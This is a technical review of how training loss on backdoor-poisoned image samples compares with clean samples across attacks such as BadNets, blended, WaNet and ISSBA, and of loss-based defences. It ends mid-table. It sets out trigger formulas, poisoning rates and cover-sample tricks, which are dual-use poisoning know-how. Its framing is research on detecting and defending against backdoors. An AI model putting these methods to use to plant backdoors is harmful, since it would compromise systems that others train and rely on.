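# Training Loss on Backdoor-Poisoned Samples Compared with Clean Samples, across Attacks and Architectures

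## What is a poisoned sample, and how is its training loss tracked?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a particular mark, while the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with some of the examples that someone else will use to train the model, without touching the model itself. The model then learns the backdoor during ordinary training. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) specify that the attacker can alter the training set in any way but cannot control the network's structure or how the user trains it.

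An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any pattern that predicts a label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this by pasting a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, onto pictures of stop signs and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. An attack can succeed with very few poisoned samples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 pictures of people wearing the same purple sunglasses to a dataset of about 600,000 face images. The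 trained network identified more than 90% of test faces with the glasses as the person the attackers had chosen.

Networks often fit poisoned samples sooner than the rest of their training data. This shows in the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) plotted the loss separately for poisoned and clean images and found that it dropped first on the poisoned ones. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found the same in most of its runs but not all. How to interpret these curves depends on what the attacker added to the images and how the experimenter recorded the loss.

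### The vocabulary of an attack

The trigger is the pattern an attacker adds to an input, such as a yellow square. A poisoned sample is a training sample that contains the trigger and has the label the attacker wants the network to associate with it. A clean sample is one the attacker has not changed. The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to predict for inputs that contain the trigger.

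The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images and a rate of 0.1% means 50. Some papers, such as *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), instead give the share of the target class that was altered. In one of that paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the share was 30% of the images of the digit 3, or roughly 1,800 images, which is 3% of the full set of 60,000.

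The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, compute it only over test images whose true class is something else:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true class of x ≠ target ],

where f is the trained model and T adds the trigger. The condition matters. With ten equally common classes, a flawless model with no backdoor at all would score 10% without it, simply by recognising the images that do belong to the target class.

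In a dirty-label attack (Huang and colleagues call it "poison-label"), the attacker changes the labels of the samples it poisons. For example, a picture of a frog with a mark in the corner is labelled "bird". The network can't get that label from the frog, so it has to use the mark. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only samples that already belong to the target class, for example by adding a mark to pictures of real birds labelled "bird". A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. But the network can get the label right from the bird alone, so Barni and colleagues found that they had to alter a much larger fraction of images than dirty-label attackers do.

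### How the attacks alter an image

A patch attack overwrites a small area of the image. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues brightened a single pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every original image. A 3 × 3 pattern is common for colour photographs and covers less than 1% of a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image.

A blended attack spreads the trigger over the whole picture at partial transparency. Chen and colleagues mixed faces with a Hello Kitty cartoon or with a fixed image of random noise, by the formula

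x' = a·t + (1 − a)·x,

where x is the original image, t the trigger image and a the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. With a = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 250 becomes 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. If a may vary from pixel to pixel, the same formula covers the patch as well: a is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.

A warping attack distorts the image slightly without adding content. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements for a coarse grid of points (4 × 4 in its experiments), interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole image, and takes each pixel's colour from a slightly shifted position. It applies the same field to every poisoned image. Its training data also includes cover samples, which have a nearly identical warp but keep their true label. Wu and colleagues classify WaNet's trigger as sample-specific, presumably because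 the same warp changes different pixels in different images.

Other triggers are sample-specific by design. In the attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a generator network reads each image and produces a pattern for that image, and training pushes the generator towards patterns that have no effect on any other picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, use a network that hides a short text string in the image as faint noise. The string can stay the same throughout, while the noise that encodes it differs from image to image. (This attack goes by the names ISSBA and SSBA.)

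The input-aware attack and WaNet were both designed for an attacker who controls the training, which data poisoning does not allow. For the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* experiments, Li and colleagues therefore used a ready-made input-aware generator to produce a poisoned dataset, then trained on it normally.

The usual clean-label triggers are a sinusoid and a corner pattern on altered images. Barni and colleagues add faint stripes to images of the target class by shifting the brightness in column j by Δ·sin(2πjf/m), where m is the image width in pixels, f the number of waves across it and Δ the strength. For traffic signs, they used f = 6 and Δ = 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Turner and colleagues first make target-class images harder to recognise, either by adding adversarial noise (small changes computed to mislead another classifier) or by using an image generator to shift them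 part of the way towards a different class. They then stamp a pattern in the corner, so that the network can learn the pattern more easily than the object in the image.

### Cross-entropy and the loss gap

For each image a classifier outputs one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss on a sample is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the sample's label:

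loss = −ln p.

A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes gives the label a probability of 0.1, so its loss is ln 10 = 2.30. The loss is 0.105 when the label's probability is 0.9, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The starting loss depends on the number of classes. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 3.76.

For a poisoned sample, the label in this formula is the one in the training set. If the network still classifies the frog labelled "bird" as a frog, the loss is high, and it falls only as the network learns to predict "bird". A low loss on dirty-label poisoned samples means that the network has learned the backdoor or memorised those particular images. The attack success rate on fresh test images distinguishes between the two.

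The loss on a poisoned sample also depends on which network computes it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and measured its loss on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 samples were dirty-label poison. The poisoned samples tended to have high loss, and about 20 of them were among the 300 samples with the highest loss. The classifier had never learned the trigger, so its loss on these samples reflected only their wrong labels. Training loss is computed with the network that is learning from the poisoned samples, and that network can lower the loss by learning the trigger.

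An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch is 391 updates of the network's weights, so the network can change a lot within one epoch. A loss trajectory is the loss at each epoch, either for one sample or averaged over a group. The loss gap is the average loss on clean samples minus the average loss on poisoned samples at the same point in training, so it is positive when the poisoned samples have the lower average loss. Exposures are the total number of times the network has been shown any poisoned sample during training. After two epochs, 5,000 poisoned images give 10,000 exposures, while 50 poisoned images give only 100.

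The following numbers are invented. They describe a ten-class problem with a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Epoch | Clean average | Poisoned average | Loss gap | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.90 | −0.20 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

After the first epoch, the network's loss is slightly higher on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones. In epoch 2, the clean loss is 1.20 and the poisoned loss is 0.30, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.74 on the label. This difference of 0.90 is the largest in any epoch. The ratio is largest in epoch 3, where the clean loss is more than ten times the poisoned loss, so that epoch would stand out most on a plot with a logarithmic axis. By epoch 5, the clean loss has fallen nearly to the level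 of the poisoned loss, though real networks usually need far more than five epochs for that.

### Choices that change the curve

Two experimenters could train the same network on the same poisoned data and still publish different loss curves, in part because of averaging. Suppose the network gives 90 of 100 poisoned samples a probability of 0.9 on their label and the other ten a probability of 0.01. The average loss is 0.56, although no sample has a loss near that value. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues caution that some poisoned samples can keep a high loss even when the average they report for the group is near zero. Individual losses show this spread and how far the clean and poisoned groups overlap.

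The reported loss also depends on when it is measured. The method that takes less compute is to record each sample's loss as its batch goes through training, then average these losses at the end of the epoch. Because the weights change throughout the epoch, the first losses in that average come from a much less trained network than the last. If the loss on poisoned samples falls abruptly from 2.30 to 0.10 halfway through the first epoch, the average for that epoch is about 1.20, while a separate pass over the data after the epoch, with the weights fixed, gives 0.10. The drop therefore seems to happen an epoch later in a plot of the running averages. Layers such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network only during training, can also make the two methods give different results.

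Many training pipelines apply augmentation, randomly cropping, shifting or flipping each image before passing it to the network. The loss may be recorded on the augmented image or the original, and a crop can remove a trigger in the corner. Li and colleagues applied no augmentation to the attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, reasoning that it weakens them.

The average loss on clean samples normally covers all classes, including the difficult ones, while the poisoned samples in a clean-label attack all come from the target class. If that class is easy, part of the loss gap would exist without any trigger, and clean samples from that class alone would be a fairer baseline.

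### Who can draw two curves

Experimenters poison the data themselves and keep a list of the images they altered. After each epoch, they use the list to separate the losses of poisoned and clean samples, then average each group. Someone who receives the dataset without the list can compute the same losses but cannot group them this way. Li and colleagues design their defence for this situation, assuming that the defender controls the training but does not know how many samples are poisoned or how they are distributed.

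In the invented run, the recipient would see only the last column of the table, where the loss falls steadily from 1.72 to 0.05 with no sign of a second group. Ranking the images by individual loss and inspecting the lowest helps somewhat. But plain, typical clean images also reach a low loss early, and even a dataset with no poison has some images with low losses.

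## How early did the gap open in the first measurements?

Early evidence was against a positive loss gap. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) found that networks in their first epochs were more accurate on clean samples than on corrupted ones, and one of the corruptions they tested was a backdoor. In 2021, Li and colleagues found that loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in all nine attacks they measured. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and networks of the same family.

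### A backdoor that networks learned late

Shen and Sanghavi studied bad training data in general. After each epoch, they checked whether the network's prediction for each training sample matched its label. They did this for CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly wrong, with 40% systematically wrong (one class consistently mistaken for another), and with 250 backdoor images. They made a similar comparison for an image generator trained on a mix of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In all four cases, the network fit the clean samples better early in training.

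The backdoor was a dirty-label patch attack. The 250 poisoned images made up 5% of the target class, or 0.5% of the training set. Each had a small L- or X-shaped mark and a label that didn't match its true class. In one dataset, marked automobiles had the label "bird". Although the networks had learned the poisoned samples less well than the clean ones at the start, after ordinary training they assigned between 96.3% and 98.1% of marked test images to the target class.

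A group can have lower accuracy without having higher average loss, because accuracy counts only whether the network's top choice is right. But Shen and Sanghavi's defence gives a good indication that the poisoned images had higher loss too. It trains a network briefly, ranks all the samples by loss, discards the 2% with the highest loss (1,000 images on CIFAR-10) and starts again with a fresh network on the rest. After four such rounds and one full training run, the attack success rate was between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images had changed by at most about half a percentage point. The attack would have survived if the cut had kept the 250 poisoned images, so most of them must have been among the 1,000 images with the highest loss.

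Only the first round is evidence about learning speed, because only then did the network train on all 250 poisoned images. Once most of them are gone, the next network has little chance to learn the trigger. The remaining ones would then have a high loss just because their labels are wrong, and later rounds would remove most of them anyway. The filter performed poorly without early stopping, presumably because a fully trained network has fitted the poisoned images too.

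Shen and Sanghavi also proved results about their method for generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of input features through a fixed function. The proofs assume that the bad samples have wrong outputs and ordinary inputs, so they don't cover backdoor samples, whose inputs are also altered in a way that predicts the label. Shen and Sanghavi end the paper by asking why losses evolve this way in neural networks, and when they would not.

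### Nine attacks on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues found many such cases. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a WideResNet-16-1, a narrow 16-layer convolutional network, on each poisoned dataset for 100 epochs without augmentation. They started the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 20 and 70.

Five of the attacks were the BadNets patch, a blended pattern of random pixels, the input-aware attack (labelled "Dynamic"), the sinusoid of Barni and colleagues ("SIG") and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues ("CL"). The Trojan attack uses a patch computed to strongly activate particular neurons. The other three work on an image's features, which are the network's internal representation of it. Feature collision makes small changes to an image that bring its features close to those of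 an image from another class. The latent backdoor uses a trigger computed to move an image's features towards those of the target class. The deep feature space trojan (DFST) uses a generator network to give the whole image a particular visual style.

For all nine attacks, the average cross-entropy loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of them, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. It took longer to get that low for the sinusoid, latent backdoor and feature collision attacks. The table shows these results alongside the attack success rates of networks trained without a defence. Figures for 1% poisoning are available for six of the attacks.

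| Attack | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs | Success at 10% poisoning | Success at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | yes | 100% | 99.52% |
| Trojan | yes | 100% | 97.11% |
| Blended | yes | 100% | 99.48% |
| Input-aware | yes | 100% | 99.87% |
| Clean-label (CL) | yes | 99.83% | 54.39% |
| DFST | yes | 99.76% | – |
| Sinusoid (SIG) | no | 99.46% | 62.13% |
| Latent backdoor | no | 99.13% | – |
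| Feature collision | no | 88.52% | – |

For the six fast attacks, the loss started at about 2.30, and nearly all of its drop happened within two epochs, or 10,000 exposures. The curves are plotted by epoch, so they can't show the timing much more precisely.

Li and colleagues attribute the speed to the difference between the two tasks. A clean dataset contains difficult images that the network needs many epochs to fit, whereas the attacker adds an explicit link between one pattern and one class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about a tenth of the samples in each batch push the weights towards that link.

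The two clean-label attacks targeted class 0, the airplanes, and CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 airplanes in its training set. If the attacks altered 10% of the whole dataset, as the paper's description implies, they poisoned every airplane. The "poisoned" curve would then be the loss curve for the entire class, with no clean airplanes for comparison.

The same paper includes curves for two other datasets, but only for BadNets, Trojan and the blended attack, again at 10% poisoning. One is GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, with the same network and a learning rate of 0.01. The other is a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a deeper network called ResNet-34. Li and colleagues present these as similar results and don't discuss the individual curves. The ImageNet subset has only 12,406 images, so about 1,240 were poisoned, and two epochs gave about 2,500 exposures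 to poisoned images, a quarter of the number on CIFAR-10. All six networks ended with attack success rates of at least 99.8%.

In training runs on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on the poisoned samples fell faster at higher rates.

### Why the two results differ

Li and colleagues remarked that the earlier finding covered only simple attacks like BadNets. That limitation can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because BadNets was one of the six fast attacks in their own experiment.

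The number of poisoned images is a better candidate explanation. Shen and Sanghavi used 250, and Li and colleagues used 5,000. After two epochs, the first network had been trained on poisoned images 500 times and the second 10,000 times, counting repeats. With 250 images, it takes 40 epochs to reach 10,000 exposures, half the 80 epochs Shen and Sanghavi used for ordinary training in their label-noise experiments. The CIFAR-10 batches in those experiments held 256 images. At that batch size, an average batch would contain one or two of the 250 poisoned images, compared with about 26 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The BadNets curves at three poisoning rates also support this explanation.

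Other differences between the two laboratories' experiments could also have contributed. Shen and Sanghavi's network was probably ten times as wide (their label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 used a WideResNet-16-10), their marks had a different shape, and they plotted accuracy. But theirs is not the only such result, since Wu and colleagues later recorded BadNets runs in which the loss on poisoned samples was no lower than on clean ones.

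### Are stronger attacks learned faster?

Li and colleagues claim that poisoned samples are learned quickly, and that the loss on them drops faster for stronger attacks, as judged by success rate. They argue that a successful trigger has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attack would fail or need many more poisoned samples. They point to feature collision, which had the lowest success rate and was one of the attacks whose loss dropped slowly.

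The table gives them only weak support. The three slow attacks have the lowest success rates at 10% poisoning, but apart from feature collision, the differences are tiny. Eight of the nine attacks succeed more than 99% of the time, so their success rates are little evidence of which is stronger. For example, the sinusoid attack was slow and succeeded 99.46% of the time, while DFST was fast and succeeded 99.76% of the time. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so the two attacks differ by 27 images. Retraining the same network with a different random seed could plausibly change the result by that much.

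The success rates at 1% poisoning are a better test because they differ more between attacks. Four of the six attacks still succeed more than 97% of the time, and all four were learned quickly. The sinusoid attack drops to 62.13%, which fits the claim, since it was learned slowly. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues drops further, to 54.39%, which doesn't fit, since it was learned quickly at 10% poisoning. The test is imperfect because it compares learning speed at one poisoning rate with success at another. Also, the two attacks that weaken are both clean-label attacks, for which the number of altered images matters in a different way.

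BadNets itself fits the claim poorly. Its measured strength hardly changed between poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, where its success rates were 99.52% and 100%, but the loss fell visibly faster at the higher rate. Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor fits even worse, because its success rates were above 96% but its poisoned samples lagged behind the clean ones.

The argument is weak because a high attack success rate shows that the network learned the trigger, but not that it learned it early. Attack success is normally measured at the end of training, here after 100 epochs, and a network that takes 15 epochs to learn a trigger can end up with the same success rate as one that takes two. The data support only a weaker claim, that attacks the network had fitted within two epochs almost always succeeded at the same poisoning rate.

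### Does the gap hold for each sample?

All of the curves so far are averages, which can hide a few samples with a high loss. If 50 of the 5,000 poisoned samples had a loss of 4.61 and the rest had a loss of 0.01, the average would be only 0.056. Those 50 samples may still matter, since the Trojan and input-aware attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, according to Li and colleagues. They give this as one reason why deleting the low-loss samples early in training would not stop an attack.

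They also trained for 20 epochs on data with 10% BadNets poison, then counted how many of the 1% of samples with the lowest loss were poisoned. With ordinary training, the share was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 21% on the ImageNet subset. Picking samples at random would have given 10%.

| Dataset | Samples in the lowest 1% | Poisoned among them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | about 130 | 50 |
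| GTSRB | about 393 | about 349 | 39 |
| ImageNet subset | about 124 | about 26 | 12 |

On two of the three datasets, most of the samples with the very lowest losses were clean. On CIFAR-10, about 370 of the 500 samples with the lowest losses were clean, which is 0.8% of the 45,000 clean images. The average loss can still be much higher for clean images than for poisoned ones when a few hundred very easy clean images have slightly lower losses than most of the poisoned ones. When thousands of samples have a loss close to zero, tiny differences determine which are in the lowest 1%.

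The count was also made late, at epoch 20. The poisoned loss had bottomed out at epoch 2, so the clean loss had 18 more epochs to fall. Li and colleagues warn that many clean samples have a low loss by then. A count at epoch 2 or 3 might have shown a much higher share of poisoned samples.

It is unclear why GTSRB did so much better. The network learns traffic signs more easily (97.87% clean accuracy, compared with 89.12% on CIFAR-10), so one would expect more clean images with very low losses, but there were fewer. The learning rate on GTSRB was ten times lower, which may have kept the clean losses from falling as far in 20 epochs, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the other differences between the datasets.

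Differences between classes add to the overlap. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, point out that a single training-loss threshold can miss poisoned samples because average loss differs between classes. If trucks are easier to classify than cats, selecting the lowest-loss samples across the whole dataset will collect clean truck images along with poisoned samples.

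### Training that widens the gap

Li and colleagues got much purer results by changing the training. Their method replaces the loss ℓ of each sample with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where γ is a threshold, usually 0.5. As long as a sample's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 on the label. The clean samples then tend to hover around the threshold, while the poisoned ones drop well below it, because the network learns them so much faster. With γ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, every one of the samples in the lowest 1% was poisoned, on all three datasets. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training, since a cross-entropy loss is never negative, and this is where the figures of 26%, 89% and 21% come from.

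The jump from 26% to 100% on CIFAR-10 means that the network treated the two groups differently, and that ordinary training had hidden much of the difference by epoch 20 because the clean losses fell as well. But the 100% comes from a network trained with a modified objective, so it doesn't directly measure how well the losses separate the two groups under ordinary training.

The precision test also used only BadNets, one of the fast attacks. Li and colleagues concluded from it that the choice of γ hardly matters. But Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried the method on six attacks and found it sensitive to γ, because triggers differ in how fast a network learns them. They had to search over six values from 0 to 0.5 to get its best performance.

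Zhao and Wressnegger also examined the distribution of individual losses in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned by a blended attack (a Hello Kitty picture at 10% opacity). After the first 20 epochs, most of the poisoned samples had a low loss, but some clean samples had losses just as low, so no fixed threshold could separate the two groups exactly. They also state that the majority of low-loss samples were poisoned. That is a higher share than the 26% that Li and colleagues measured among the lowest 1% of losses on the same dataset, but the attack, the network and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) all differed, and "low loss" here isn't defined as the lowest 1%.

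They used a different loss for this comparison, the reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label probability p is

reverse loss = C · (1 − p),

where C is a constant, about 9.2 judging by the threshold of C/2 ≈ 4.6 that they report. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy it can't exceed C. At p = 0.9 the reverse loss is 0.92, and at p = 0.01 it is 9.1. Zhao and Wressnegger find that it separates the groups more clearly on a histogram, and it makes a fixed threshold easier to choose. It can't change the ranking, however. Both losses depend only on p, and both fall as p rises, so for a given network they put the samples in exactly the same order. Any clean sample that sits among the poisoned ones under one loss does so under the other.

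To separate poisoned samples from clean ones, Zhao and Wressnegger train the network again on the half of the data with the lowest losses, where the poisoned samples are concentrated, and raise the loss on samples from the other half. Repeating this produces a network that performs very well on the backdoor but badly on the ordinary task. Even after 20 rounds, most of the clean images of the target class were still among the low-loss samples, probably because a network so biased towards that class also classifies them correctly. A further step, using the network from the first round, removed many of these. For the blended attack, the final set of suspects contained all 5,000 poisoned images and about 2,160 clean ones, so only 69.79% of the set was poisoned.

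In another experiment, they replaced some clean images with copies of a single clean image, to see whether an attacker could create a decoy. When the copied image belonged to the target class, the method's F1 score fell from 82% to 66% for the blended attack and from 80% to 53% for WaNet, the warping attack. F1 combines the share of suspects that are really poisoned with the share of poisoned samples found. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, the score fell for WaNet because the repeated image is easier for the network to learn than the faint warp. A clean image can therefore get a low loss, as a poisoned one does, if it is repeated often enough in training.

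## Do blended, warped and sample-specific triggers behave like patches?

In most published measurements, networks fit blended triggers about as early as patches. In Li and colleagues' nine-attack experiment, they learned input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, just as fast. Networks seem to take longer to fit WaNet's warp, but the evidence is indirect. Indirect evidence also suggests that they learn quickly from ISSBA, which hides a text string in the image as faint noise. All these results are for dirty-label attacks on convolutional networks.

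### The published measurements

The loss curves in Li and colleagues (2021) cover a patch, a blended pattern and input-aware triggers, but no warping trigger. Three later papers on defences measure other quantities. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, for six attacks, including the warping attack WaNet. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) did the same for a blended trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a shallow branch to a network and compared the gradients reaching the two branches, which show how strongly the loss drives updates to each.

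The papers do not state the exact epoch at which the poisoned loss first drops below the clean loss, so the last column gives an epoch by which it was already lower. A blank cell means the source does not give the information or did not measure loss.

| Trigger | Experiment | Network | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Augmentation | Measure | Poisoned loss lower by epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
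| Patch | Shen and Sanghavi | WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | | accuracy | |
| Patch | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | loss | 2 |
| Patch | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | entropy | |
| Patch | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-16-1 with extra branch | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | gradients | |
| Blended | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | loss | 2 |
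| Blended | Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | loss | 20 |
| Blended | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | entropy | |
| Blended | Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5% | | entropy | |
| Patch and blended | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | GTSRB | 10% | none | loss | |
| Patch and blended | Li and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ImageNet subset | 10% | none | loss | |
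| Input-aware | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | loss | 2 |
| Input-aware | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | entropy | |
| Input-aware | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-16-1 with extra branch | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | gradients | |
| Warping (WaNet) | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | entropy | |
| Warping (WaNet) | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-16-1 with extra branch | CIFAR-10 | 10% | | gradients | |

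Several independent groups have measured patches and blended triggers. Their results for patches disagree. Shen and Sanghavi's network learned its poisoned samples late, and Wu and colleagues found the same in some BadNets runs. The input-aware loss curve comes from one group. Both WaNet entries come from one laboratory, and neither includes loss measurements. None of these experiments tracked ISSBA.

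The 20 in the table is the epoch at which Zhao and Wressnegger examined the losses, so the losses may have crossed much earlier. Their 2026 entropy curves, for the same kind of trigger at half the poisoning rate, show the network quickly becoming confident about poisoned samples.

### Entropy in place of loss

The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. It is 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely and close to 0 when the network is sure of one class. Unlike the loss, it ignores the label. Suppose a network gives "frog" a probability of 0.99 for a triggered frog labelled "bird", and splits the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The entropy is only 0.08, but the loss is 6.8. Low entropy on poisoned samples is therefore evidence of a learned trigger only while the network is still unsure about ordinary images, as it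 is in the first epochs.

Zhu and colleagues trained normally on the whole dataset for one epoch, which gave 5,000 exposures. They report that poisoned samples then had much lower average entropy than clean ones, although some poisoned samples still had higher entropy than most clean ones. From the second epoch on, they trained only on samples with entropy below a threshold. This concentrated the training on poisoned samples, so the rest of the curve doesn't show how fast an ordinary network learns.

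After three epochs, the last two on the filtered samples, the network had separated most of the BadNets and blended samples but only part of the WaNet and input-aware ones. To test how much the missed samples mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained a second network on the samples the filter had let through. The attack success rate was 10% for BadNets, 77% for the blended attack, 91% for WaNet and 93% for the input-aware attack. These figures exaggerate the differences in learning speed, because some attacks need very few poisoned samples. Li and colleagues' blended attack succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 1%, so a filter could catch nine tenths of such samples and still leave enough for the attack to work.

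The gradient measurements suggest that networks start to learn warps early too. At initialisation, the gradients reaching the two branches were about equal for both poisoned and clean samples. Within six epochs, the ratio between them had risen sharply on poisoned samples but stayed near 1 on clean ones. The rise occurred in all eight attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried in 2026, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. An ordinary network might take longer, because the extra branch had an attention layer meant to pick out triggers. Zhu and colleagues also argue that complex triggers are harder for the branch to capture stably in the first epochs. When they left out the parts of their method that build on what each branch learned in the previous epoch, the defence failed against WaNet and the input-aware attack. It also failed against BadNets, so trigger complexity can't be the whole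 explanation.

### Why a warp could take longer

A patch puts the same pixel values in the same place in every poisoned image. A blended trigger is nearly as regular because it changes each pixel by a·(t − x), and the a·t term is the same in every image. A filter in the network's first layer can respond to that fixed pattern whatever the picture shows.

A warp adds no pattern of its own. If m(u) is the displacement at position u, the new image is

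x'(u) = x(u + m(u)) ≈ x(u) + m(u)·∇x(u),

where ∇x(u) is the slope of the brightness at that point. The field m is the same for every image, but the slope is not. Suppose the field takes a pixel's colour from half a pixel to the right. If brightness rises by 40 per pixel there, the pixel becomes 20 brighter. If it falls by 40 per pixel, the pixel becomes 20 darker, and in a patch of even sky nothing changes. Over many photographs these changes largely cancel out, so there are no fixed pixel values to match. The network first needs features that locate edges, and then has to recognise that edges in different parts of the picture are slightly displaced in a consistent way. In terms of pixels, one warp is a whole family of distortions.

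Sample-specific triggers also form a family, in this case because a single network generates them. The input-aware generator produces a new pattern for each image, and the classifier must learn what those patterns have in common. This could be easy if the patterns share certain colours or textures. Li and colleagues recorded near-zero loss after two epochs, which suggests that it was easy in their experiment. ISSBA's noise also comes from a single network, so it might be recognisable in the same way.

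A warp can also leave a simpler clue. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained on plain warped images reached high attack success by learning pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. Blur is one possible artefact. Shifting an image by half a pixel averages neighbouring pixels, but a whole-pixel shift doesn't, so a fixed warping field blurs every image most strongly in the same places. A network that relied on such a clue could learn to recognise warped images almost as fast as images with a blended trigger.

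### Cover samples

Nguyen and Tran added cover samples to stop networks from relying on artefacts, because Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a trained network for a small trigger, had detected the networks that did. To make each cover sample, they added random noise to the warping field at every pixel and kept the image's true label. In their standard setting, 10% of the training images are poisoned and 20% are cover samples. The input-aware attack similarly uses cross-trigger samples, which are images that carry a pattern generated for a different image but keep their own true labels. In the version Zhu and colleagues used, cross-trigger samples and poisoned samples each make up 10% of the data.

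Cover samples make a crude trigger detector costly. Suppose a network can tell that an image is warped but not whether the warp is the attacker's. With two cover samples for each poisoned one, only a third of warped images have the target label for that reason. The network minimises its average loss by giving the target class a probability of 1/3 on all of them, and its loss on the poisoned samples is then

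−ln(1/3) = 1.10.

If the model raised the target label's probability to 0.9, its loss on poisoned samples would fall to 0.105, but its loss on cover samples would be at least 2.30. For the input-aware attack, with equal numbers of poisoned and cross-trigger samples, the corresponding loss is −ln(1/2) = 0.69. Without cover samples, the loss on poisoned samples could fall to zero.

So a positive loss gap could still open early, while the clean loss is above 1.10. The poisoned loss would then stall until the network learned the finer distinction, and the gap could close or turn negative if the clean loss kept falling in the meantime. A plot of WaNet's loss by epoch would show whether this happens, as long as cover samples were plotted separately. Counting them as clean would raise the clean average and make the gap look larger.

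The closest thing to a test comes from *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, where Zhu and colleagues used cover samples for WaNet on CIFAR-10 but not on the ImageNet subset. After filtering and a further round of training with strong augmentation, these attack success rates remained:

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WaNet with cover samples) | 1.94% | 4.94% | 75.33% |
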